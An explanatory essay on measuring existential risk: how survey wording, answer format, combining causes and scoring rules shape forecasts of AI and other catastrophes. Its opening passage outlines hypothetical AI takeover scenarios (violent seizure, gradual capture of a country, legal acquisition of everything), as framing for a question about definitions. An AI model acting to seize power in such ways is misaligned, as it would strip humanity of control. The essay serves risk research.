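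How much this omission matters depends on what forecasters expect a takeover to look like. Greenblatt thought that the economy would grow enormously after a takeover and that whoever was in power would probably keep some humans alive. Greenblatt therefore estimated that the 2023 definition captured only about a quarter of existential catastrophes from AI takeover. A forecaster who agreed and put the total risk of such catastrophes at 40% would have had to answer about 10%.

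Greenblatt described several ways this could happen. AIs might seize power violently and kill billions of people, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, which could still support a very large digital population. They might gain control of an AI company, form a partnership with a powerful country and slowly take over that country, without mass killing becoming useful to them. Or they might win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. In a stranger case, AIs would kill almost everyone, freeze fewer than a million people, and restore humanity later.

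Only the violent versions would count as a catastrophe in the XPT. The GDP test in the 2023 definition would miss every version, because an economy run by AIs for their own purposes could be thousands of times larger than today's. Greenblatt accepted that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful versions are, since everyone now alive could live a full and comfortable life. The peaceful versions count as existential only for someone who cares who controls the long-term future.

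Rosenberg replied that the definition seemed to have captured much of the risk for the concerned participants in this study, and that the large gap in forecasts of 60% deaths showed that the dispute went beyond extinction. Both points are fair, but they don't show how much takeover risk the question missed, because a takeover that killed few people wouldn't count as 60% deaths either. Christiano's estimates suggest that it could be a lot, since he gave AI takeover a 22% probability and half of that was for futures in which most people survive.

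The wider question about the next thousand years did include low well-being as an outcome, so it would count a miserable life under AI rule. But if AIs ran the world permanently and people rated their lives at 7 out of 10, none of the question's outcomes would have occurred.

The two discussed how to ask about takeover directly. Greenblatt suggested testing whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Since people might choose to hand over power, the test would also require that either nobody intended these AIs as successors, or the people who appointed them would later judge that it would have been much better to appoint better-aligned AIs or keep control themselves. Greenblatt thought it unfortunate that the wording had to be so complicated. The test would also be hard to apply, because a judge would have to decide whether AIs could easily kill or torture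 people even if they had never tried.

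## What do experiments show about wording and answer format?

The XPT, the 2023 collaboration and Metaculus asked different people different questions, so their forecasts could differ because of the questions or the people. An experiment can isolate the effect of the question by randomly assigning members of one group to different versions of it.

The main example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in a journal in October 2025. It reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted took part. If participants were unusually worried about AI, the survey's estimates of danger would be too high for every version of a question. Comparisons between versions would still be fair, because participants were assigned to them at random.

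### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the participants estimated the chance of reaching that point within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 34 years when the question fixed the years, but after 17 when it fixed the probabilities. Two similar groups should have produced roughly the same curve, since both versions ask for three points on it. Fixed years had also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

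The survey's headline date, 2047, combines the two halves, which separately would have given 2057 and 2040. That 17-year gap is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the headline date moved 13 years closer over a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Someone who compared a fixed-years survey from one year with a fixed-probabilities survey from the next could easily mistake the effect of the format for a change in respondents' opinions.

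One plausible explanation is that asking people for the year when the chance reaches 90% encourages them to assume that machines will eventually reach the milestone. Someone asked about the chance in the next ten years can give a low number. A few participants answered "never" when asked for a year, and Grace and colleagues recorded this as 100 million years.

These dates are for an AI milestone, so any lesson about dates of catastrophe is an inference. Asking for the year when the probability reaches 50% or 90% would probably cause at least as much trouble in questions about catastrophe, because many forecasters put the total risk below 50%.

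The method of combining answers would also fail for extinction. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The cumulative probability of a gamma distribution always approaches 100% over time, which may be tolerable for a milestone that most respondents expect. But if someone gives human extinction a 2% chance within 10 years, 4% within 20 and 5% within 50, and thinks the danger will then be over, the fitted curve would still put the eventual chance of extinction at 100%.

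The respondents made these forecasts in October 2023, before three years of rapid progress in AI, so their estimate of 2047 is too old to quote as what researchers currently expect.

### Tasks or occupations

The survey also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task. Yet the combined forecast gave full automation a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence. The gap was also more than 60 years in the two earlier surveys. The years for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation.

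This comparison is less well controlled than the one between fixed years and fixed probabilities, because the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, participants estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may well have led them to give a later date for automating all occupations. So we can't attribute all of the 69-year difference to the words "task" and "occupation".

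A questionnaire about catastrophe could have the same problem. People might give a later year for the death of the last human if they first describe who would be hardest to kill, although the survey did not test this.

### Three questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues also gave each participant one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also answered a broader question, in which they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

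| Question | Answers | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| General: AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Control: human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 51% |
| 100-year: AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 38% |

The most surprising result is that more people put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher when asked about losing control of AI than when asked about AI in general. The general question covers every disaster that the control question does, so nobody can consistently think that extinction from losing control is more likely. It also covers other disasters, such as terrorists using a perfectly obedient system to design a pathogen.

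The four-point gap could be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is nearly five points for groups of this size. But the share for the control question should have been clearly lower than for the general question. Elsewhere in the survey, 73% of respondents said that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. If people had included that danger when answering the general question, the share for that question should have been well above 51%. They may not have thought of it, or they may have had a single figure for "AI doom" and given it for whichever version they got.

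The medians exaggerate the difference between the two questions. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was just under half for the general question and just over half for the question that mentioned control. Because few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, this small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

The 100-year limit lowered the share by six points. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small for a limit that excludes everything after 2123. A small effect is reasonable for someone who expects machines to outperform people by 2047 and thinks the danger will follow soon afterwards. It is harder to reconcile with the 2116 date for full automation. Someone who accepted that date, and thought that only fully automated labour could threaten humanity, would see a nearly 50% chance that the dangerous period starts after the limit.

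The "extremely bad" question produced the lowest share, with a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. It should have produced the highest, because it has no deadline, asks respondents to assume very capable AI, and includes outcomes other than extinction. Some respondents may have classed permanent disempowerment as "on balance bad" instead.

In the 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10%. Just over a year later, that share had fallen by ten points, although the wording had not changed. The drop was as large as the widest gap between the three versions of the extinction question. The median probability stayed at 5%.

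Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of stories in January 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and suggests that the survey may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective. But nobody in the survey gave a probability for extinction alone, because every version of the question also covered disempowerment or other extremely bad outcomes.

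### Asking without naming a danger

All these versions ask respondents about extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to such questions in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, arguing that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own survey, run from University College London in June and July 2024, included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words.

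Of 4,260 researchers, 3,718 wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Adding "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) brings the total to at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into several categories.

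O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to speculative, long-term dangers. The figure is good evidence that few researchers think of extinction first, but it is little evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because a share of top worries can't be converted into a probability. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about fake videos, which already exist, while another who gives it a 0.1% chance may worry about nothing else.

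The 2023 survey's questions about concern produced a similar ranking. Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios, and the spread of false information came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh in the ranking by extreme concern. The surveys' results are fairly similar where their questions are alike, and much of the apparent conflict between 3.4% and 38–51% arises because one figure measures worry and the other is based on probability estimates.

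The samples also differed. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited preprint authors, including some social scientists who study AI, and paid them nothing, while Grace and colleagues offered $50. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so).

Even within the London survey, the answers depended on the format. The use of data without consent was among the top three harms that respondents ticked on a list, but only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data when asked to write down their main worry. Respondents could tick any number of harms but were asked to write down only one, which may explain much of the difference.

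### Percentages or odds

The public survey that accompanied the XPT found a far larger effect. The organisers asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median was 5%, close to the XPT experts' 6%. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) found the same U.S. median for extinction this century in a separate set of studies.

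In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" instead. They also saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming U.S. president (1 in 10 million).

| Extinction by 2100 | Median percentage | Median odds, after examples | Percentage answer is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
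| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The typical graduate put the chance of extinction at about 5% in the first format, but in the second rated it less likely than a given baby growing up to be president.

Neither answer can be taken as what the graduates really believed, since many of them had probably never put a number on human extinction. Someone with only a vague sense that it is possible but very unlikely could express that as 5% or as 1 in 15 million. The ratio between dangers changed less than the numbers themselves. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when the graduates answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds.

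The same problem affects judgements about what to do. Coleman and colleagues found that people thought the chance of extinction would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. An estimate of 5% is a sixth of that threshold, and 1 in 15 million is far below it. But people who had been thinking in odds might have set a much lower threshold.

The experiment changed both the answer scale and the examples, so we can't tell which of them mattered. To find out, researchers could give some people the same rare examples as percentages, with death from lightning at about 0.0003%, and give others the "1 in X" scale with only common events such as dice rolls. It would also help to give each person both formats in random order. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used such a design for ordinary forecasting questions in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile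 Forecasts*. Their 1,147 participants answered two sets of questions twice, first giving probabilities and later quantiles, or the reverse.

It also isn't clear how far the result applies to experts. Grace and colleagues raise this question about their own respondents, and suggest that technical knowledge and mathematical training may make them less easily swayed. That seems likely, and the effect is probably also smaller among superforecasters, who regularly work with probabilities. More than a tenth of the XPT superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below one in five million, even though they were answering in percentages. But an effect thousands of times smaller than the public's could still matter. If a change of format lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of 100, it would fall from 3% to 0.03%.

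Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the main XPT figures might be too high or too low. One proposal, in the forum thread *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, is to test how well each forecaster handles small probabilities and then recalculate the XPT results without those who do badly.

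### Anchoring and rounding

Anchoring, the tendency to start from a number in view and adjust too little, probably explains part of the graduates' answers. An empty percentage box suggests a scale from 0 to 100, on which 5% already looks small, but the same probability written as 1 in 20 looks enormous after a list that includes 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, was slightly below the probability given in the example of the newborn president.

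The XPT's participants may also have anchored on earlier expert estimates, which were included in their background reading. Moving toward those estimates would have been sensible if they were well founded, but it would also make the new forecasts weaker as independent support for them.

Rounding adds to the problem near zero. People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to choose between 0% and 1%. An answer of 1% is 10,000 times too high, and 0% would mean the event is impossible. Averaging doesn't remove these errors. Suppose 100 people all think the chance is one in a million, but 80 write 0% and 20 write 1%. The mean is 0.2%, which is 2,000 times the chance they all believe, and the median is zero.

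An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities (2024) may show a trace of this. The most common answer for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, though the median was around 15%. Some people who answered 1% may have meant exactly that, and others may have meant "hardly any chance". That median is also more than seven times the XPT graduates' 2% for the same event, so asking for percentages doesn't guarantee similar answers either.

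Round numbers also matter higher on the scale. Grace and colleagues describe the shares for their three extinction questions as "greater than 10%" in one place and "10% or higher" in another. Because 10% is a popular answer, including or excluding the people who gave it could change the shares a lot.

People's habits with small numbers might also explain part of another XPT result. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear threats too. They may have believed that civilisation is fragile, but someone who never writes a number below 1% would also give relatively high estimates for all three threats.

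### Support theory

Anchoring and rounding don't explain why naming a particular cause, such as loss of control, fails to lower an estimate. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers an explanation. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can seem differently likely. Each description has a certain support, s, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A is its share of the total support for A and its alternative:

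P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A)).

Now suppose that A can happen in two separate ways, A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>. According to the theory,

s(A) ≤ s(A<sub>1</sub> or A<sub>2</sub>) ≤ s(A<sub>1</sub>) + s(A<sub>2</sub>).

Mentioning in one question the two ways an event could happen tends to increase the support for it, because this reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Asking about each way separately tends to increase the support further, because each gets people's full attention.

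For example, if "human extinction" has a support of 1 and "survival" has 19, the judged chance of extinction is 5%. Describing the same event as "extinction through an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, hostile AI or anything else" might raise its support to 2, which would raise the judged chance to 2/21, or about 9.5%. Spelling out the alternative has the opposite effect. If a list of reasons why people might survive doubled the support for survival to 38, the judged chance of extinction would fall from 5% to about 2.6%.

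This fits several results from the 2023 survey. The control question gives a mechanism for the disaster, which makes it easier to imagine, and that may have offset the effect of leaving out other dangers. The "extremely bad" question lists four other outcomes, so the alternatives to disaster had more support than in the extinction questions, where respondents had to think of them themselves. The questions about surgeons and the last job to be automated may have reminded people of reasons full automation would take a long time.

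Grace and colleagues didn't design their survey to test support theory, and each of these results could have other explanations. Support theory also doesn't establish which description gives the right answer. A longer description may make people overrate remote possibilities, or it may remind them of real dangers they would otherwise have forgotten. In both cases, a questionnaire that lists eight ways humanity could die out before asking for the total risk will probably get a higher answer than one that asks for the total first.

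## How do causes and conditions change a total?

A forecaster can judge the total risk directly, or estimate the risk from each cause and combine the results. Estimating each cause separately shows which ones contribute most. But the estimates seldom add up exactly to the total, and each may hold only under conditions that people omit when they quote the number.

### Combining separate causes

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, engineered pandemics 5% and nuclear war 3%. The sum is 18%, but it counts some futures twice, namely those in which two of these dangers would each have killed everyone. If the causes are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others, humanity survives only by escaping all three. The total risk is then

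1 − ∏(1 − p<sub>i</sub>),

where p<sub>i</sub> is the risk from cause i and ∏ stands for the product over all the causes. Here that is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 17.1%. The correction is small for a few modest risks but grows quickly. Ten causes at 10% each sum to 100%, while the formula gives 65%.

In this calculation, the 10% for AI is the chance that AI would kill everyone if nothing else did so first. The chance that AI actually causes extinction is slightly lower, because a pandemic or a war might do so first. The table assumes that the three hazard rates stay in the same proportion all century.

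| Cause | Risk if nothing else strikes | Chance of striking first | Fall in the total if this cause disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 9.6% | 9.2 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 5% | 4.7% | 4.4 points |
| Nuclear war | 3% | 2.8% | 2.6 points |

Humanity can go extinct only once, so the chances of each cause striking first add up exactly to the total of 17.1%. Removing AI lowers the total by only 9.2 points, because in some of the futures where AI would have caused extinction, a pandemic or a nuclear war does so instead.

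With larger risks, the order of events matters much more. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone by 2050, and engineered pandemics have a 20% chance of doing so after 2050 if humanity survives until then. The chance that a pandemic ends humanity is then 10%. A forecaster who became this worried about AI would have to halve their answer on pandemics, even if they thought pathogens were just as dangerous as before.

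A global catastrophe leaves survivors, so there can be more than one in a century. For example, a war in 2040 and a pandemic in 2070 might each kill more than 10% of humanity. A forecaster's probabilities for separate causes can therefore consistently add up to more than the total probability of at least one global catastrophe.

### Linked causes

Causes of catastrophe are rarely independent. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described how a war between major powers could lead them to invest heavily in AI, and how better AI could then make biological weapons easier to develop.

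A shared cause may change the total risk less than one would expect. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war. With a war, the risk of extinction is 30% from AI and 17% from pandemics, and without one it is 5% and 2%. Averaged across the two cases by their probability, the risks are 10% and 5%, which would combine to 14.5% if they were independent. Calculating the total separately with and without a war, then averaging, gives 13.9%. The total is slightly lower because a war raises both risks at once, so the two dangers overlap more often.

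The links between risks matter far more when the list of risks is long. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took further measures against them. "Catastrophic" here started at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, far below the usual tournament threshold. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would combine to 85%. But Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that a catastrophe is likely, because they never asked about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Eighteen risks of exactly 10% could combine to any total from 10% to 100%, depending on how they are linked.

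Forecasters' beliefs about different dangers can be linked even if the dangers themselves are unrelated. The Forecasting Research Institute found such a link between XPT participants' fears of AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons. When beliefs are linked, the average total depends on the order of the calculation. If one forecaster gives 0% to each of two independent causes and another gives 50% to each, their totals are 0% and 75%, which average 37.5%. Averaging their answers for each cause first, and then combining the averages, gives about 44%.

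### Disasters with more than one cause

NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a February 2025 exercise in which senior leaders faced a fictional pandemic that killed 60 million people. In the scenario, an extremist group had used AI to help engineer the virus. That death toll is under 1% of humanity, but a forecaster could count a much deadlier pandemic of the same kind under AI, engineered pathogens or terrorism.

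Suppose the chance of extinction by 2100 is 4% from AI without any pathogen, 3% from pandemics engineered without AI, and 2% from AI-assisted pandemics. These are three separate ways for humanity to end, so the total is 9%. Someone who counts AI-assisted pandemics under both headings will answer 6% for AI and 5% for pandemics. Adding those gives 11%, and the formula for independent risks gives 10.7%, both of which are too high.

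The mixed cases also make AI's share of the risk ambiguous. AI is involved in 67% of the total, but it acts without a pathogen in only 44%. Pathogens are involved in 56%, so the two shares add up to more than 100% and should not be drawn as slices of a pie chart. Counting the mixed cases in both shares is reasonable for deciding what to prevent, because stopping either the misuse of AI or the release of the pathogen would prevent an AI-assisted pandemic.

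A catastrophe with more than one cause can also fail to fit any category. XPT biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.01%, yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and bioweapons. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, suggests that the experts may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. The bioweapons questions covered states and non-state actors, and an AI might not count as either.

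### Unknown causes

A list of causes leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. The XPT allows a rough check because it asked about total risk separately. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 as 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from causes that aren't human-made. These add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause.

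Support theory predicts the opposite, since naming dangers one by one tends to raise the sum. The superforecasters may have included dangers outside the list in their total. But medians for separate dangers don't have to add up to the median total, and the figure for pathogens comes from a separate survey, so the half of the total that the listed dangers don't account for isn't a reliable estimate of unknown risk.

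Humanity's long record of surviving natural hazards puts an upper limit on estimates of the risk from natural dangers, including unknown ones, but not on estimates of the risk from technologies that don't exist yet.

### Ord's table

Ord's 2020 estimates include a separate line for unforeseen dangers. The figures below are the probabilities he gave for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. They come from the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) and the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

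| Cause | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million |
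| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1 billion |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The separate estimates in the table sum to 19.0%, or combine to 17.8% if the risks are independent, compared with Ord's total of one in six (16.7%). The remaining gap isn't worth explaining, because Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. AI is the largest risk in the table, and without it the others would combine to 8.7%. Unforeseen dangers get as much probability as engineered pandemics and 33 times as much as nuclear war.

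It isn't clear which scenarios the table's one-in-ten estimate for AI covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists several besides an AI that ignores its operators' wishes. An AI might try to obey but make a catastrophic mistake, faithfully serve a malicious operator, or upset the balance between nuclear powers as a side effect of its work. Ord mentions deliberate misuse as a separate threat, but no other line in the table is about AI. If the estimate excludes misuse, the table may understate the total risk from AI.

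### Does humanity respond?

In his estimate of one in six, Ord assumes that people will do something about these risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it is "not a business as usual estimate", and that if humanity kept mostly ignoring the dangers, his figure would be about one in three. He expects near misses with AI and engineered pathogens to make the danger hard to ignore. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove in time.

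The one in six is an average over better and worse responses. If someone thinks business as usual has a 50% chance and carries a one in three risk, and that the other 50% goes to a response that removes all the danger, their total is also one in six. Ord suggested that one in three might in one sense be the better headline, since it reflects how much risk a full effort could remove. But he kept the lower number for the table, partly because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that spending on safety stays the same, or that it keeps growing at its present rate.

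Saeri and colleagues had the same difficulty when they asked experts to answer once for business as usual and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The average chance of a catastrophic outcome fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 16.6% to about 7% for competition between developers. The researchers deliberately kept the description of these efforts brief, so experts may have imagined different policies. Neither set of answers is a forecast of what will happen, because that also requires the probability that anyone makes these efforts.

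The XPT asked for forecasts with everything taken into account, so participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. Williams counts this as a limitation and suggests asking for the risk under particular policies. A single total can hide a large disagreement about what to do. Two people might both put the risk from AI at 60%, but one thinks it would be 60% with or without an international halt to AI development, while the other thinks it would be 5% with a halt and 66% without one, and gives a halt only a 10% chance. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* warns that high estimates could become self-fulfilling if the public mistakes the second view for the first.

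A change in a forecaster's total over time is ambiguous too, because the risk itself may have changed or the forecaster may have learned more about it. Ord later made this point about climate change, where cutting emissions lowered the risk, whereas evidence that emissions warm the planet less than scientists had feared showed that the risk had been lower all along.

### Rapid and slow AI progress

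The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The event was a global catastrophe with the usual threshold of 10% of humanity, so none of these answers is an estimate of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe:

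| By the year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The ratio is largest for 2030, perhaps because a world where AI progress is slow until then could still build very powerful systems later.

Faster progress may not cause the fivefold difference in 2100. If a great-power war would speed up AI, a forecaster who assumes rapid progress should also assign a higher probability to war, and so to armies using AI disastrously. But optimists and pessimists both wrote that speed itself adds danger by leaving society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any AI disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

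With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves 5%. If both numbers came from one person, that 5% would be the chance of a catastrophe from another cause and none from AI. The chance of a catastrophe from another cause, whether or not AI also caused one, would be higher, at about 5.6% if the causes were independent.

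The institute also divided each respondent's AI figure by the same person's total. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. The 67% happens to equal 10% divided by 15%, but it didn't have to. Three imaginary panellists show why:

| | Catastrophe from AI | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Jonas | 12% | 15% | 80% |
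| Kavita | 3% | 12% | 25% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 25% |

The medians for the two risks match those in LEAP, but the median share is 25%, because the middle answer in each column comes from a different person. For the same reason, dividing the 2% for slow progress by 30% would not reliably give the panel's median total for that scenario.

Mixed causes also affect these shares. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others considered the main dangers outside AI substantial on their own. Two experts could therefore expect the same pandemics and wars but report very different shares for AI.

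None of the scenario figures is an overall forecast. That would require a probability for each scenario, including the moderate one between slow and rapid. Suppose the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 is 2% with slow progress, 4% with moderate progress and 10% with rapid progress. A forecaster who gives the scenarios 25%, 50% and 25% gets an overall risk of

0.25 × 2% + 0.50 × 4% + 0.25 × 10% = 5%.

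With weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, the answer is 7.4%.

The average expert in LEAP's first wave, in 2025, gave 23% for rapid progress, but that figure may not work as such a weight. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panellists to call it rapid, should therefore answer 23%. The institute changed the wording of its report after this criticism, according to an update on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

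In the ninth wave, experts and superforecasters also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, without assuming any scenario. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

### Unstated conditions

LEAP spelled out its scenarios. Many other estimates depend on conditions that nobody mentions:

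- Someone builds advanced AI.
- No earlier catastrophe prevents the one in question.
- Policy stays as it is.

Ord breaks his 10% estimate of the risk from AI into about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. Quoting the 20% without that condition would double his estimate for AI and raise the combined total in his table from 17.8% to 27%.

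The total can also rise because the condition becomes more likely. Replacing Ord's 50% with 80%, the median expert's probability of AGI before 2100 in LEAP's eighth wave, would raise the risk from AI to 16% and the combined total to about 23%, even if nobody changed their estimate of how dangerous advanced AI would be. The two definitions of advanced AI differ, so this is only an illustration.

When forecasters already expect powerful AI, assuming that it arrives changes their risk estimates little. Both groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave it roughly a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If powerful AI were the only possible cause of existential catastrophe, this assumption would raise the skeptics' estimate from 0.12% to 0.13% and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%.

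The second condition is easy to overlook when a question names only one danger. A forecaster might put the risk from AI between 2050 and 2100 at 20% without asking whether anyone will still be able to build it. If there is a 10% chance that a nuclear war before 2050 ends AI development for the rest of the century, the risk falls to 18%.

Many LEAP experts don't expect policy to stay as it is. The median expert in the ninth wave gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

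Adding a condition to a question can accidentally change other parts of it. In a survey after the XPT, the responding superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without that condition. The AI experts' median was 6% with the condition and 2% without it. But as Hadshar notes, the two questions defined extinction slightly differently, and the one that assumed AGI didn't require AI to be the cause. Read literally, it covered extinction from any cause, for which the tournament's medians were also 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts of all kinds, with no assumption about AGI.

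## Can forecasts about the end of humanity be scored?

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, so an employer can reward the ones whose probabilities were good. Nobody could reward a correct forecast of human extinction. A forecaster who understands this has a reason to report a lower risk than they believe, because they can be rewarded only if humanity survives.

### A rule that rewards honesty

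A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 10% chance scores 0.01 on a dry day (0.1²) and 0.81 on a wet one (0.9²).

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports r. The expected Brier score is

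q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so the best choice is r = q.

### Scoring with nobody left

Now let the event be human extinction by 2100, with scoring in 2101. If humanity is extinct, nobody works out the score or receives the prize, so the first part of the formula drops out. That leaves (1 − q)r², which is smallest when r is zero. These are the expected scores for a forecaster who believes the risk is 10%:

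| Report | Score if humanity survives | Score if it doesn't | Expected, if both count | Expected, if only survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.225 |

A forecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 10% would normally get the best expected score by reporting 10%, but if only survivors do the scoring, reporting 0% scores best. All proper scoring rules have this fault, since they give their best score to a 0% forecast when the event doesn't happen. The logarithmic rule normally deters 0% forecasts strongly, because it gives them an infinite penalty if the event happens, but after extinction nobody would be alive to receive the penalty.

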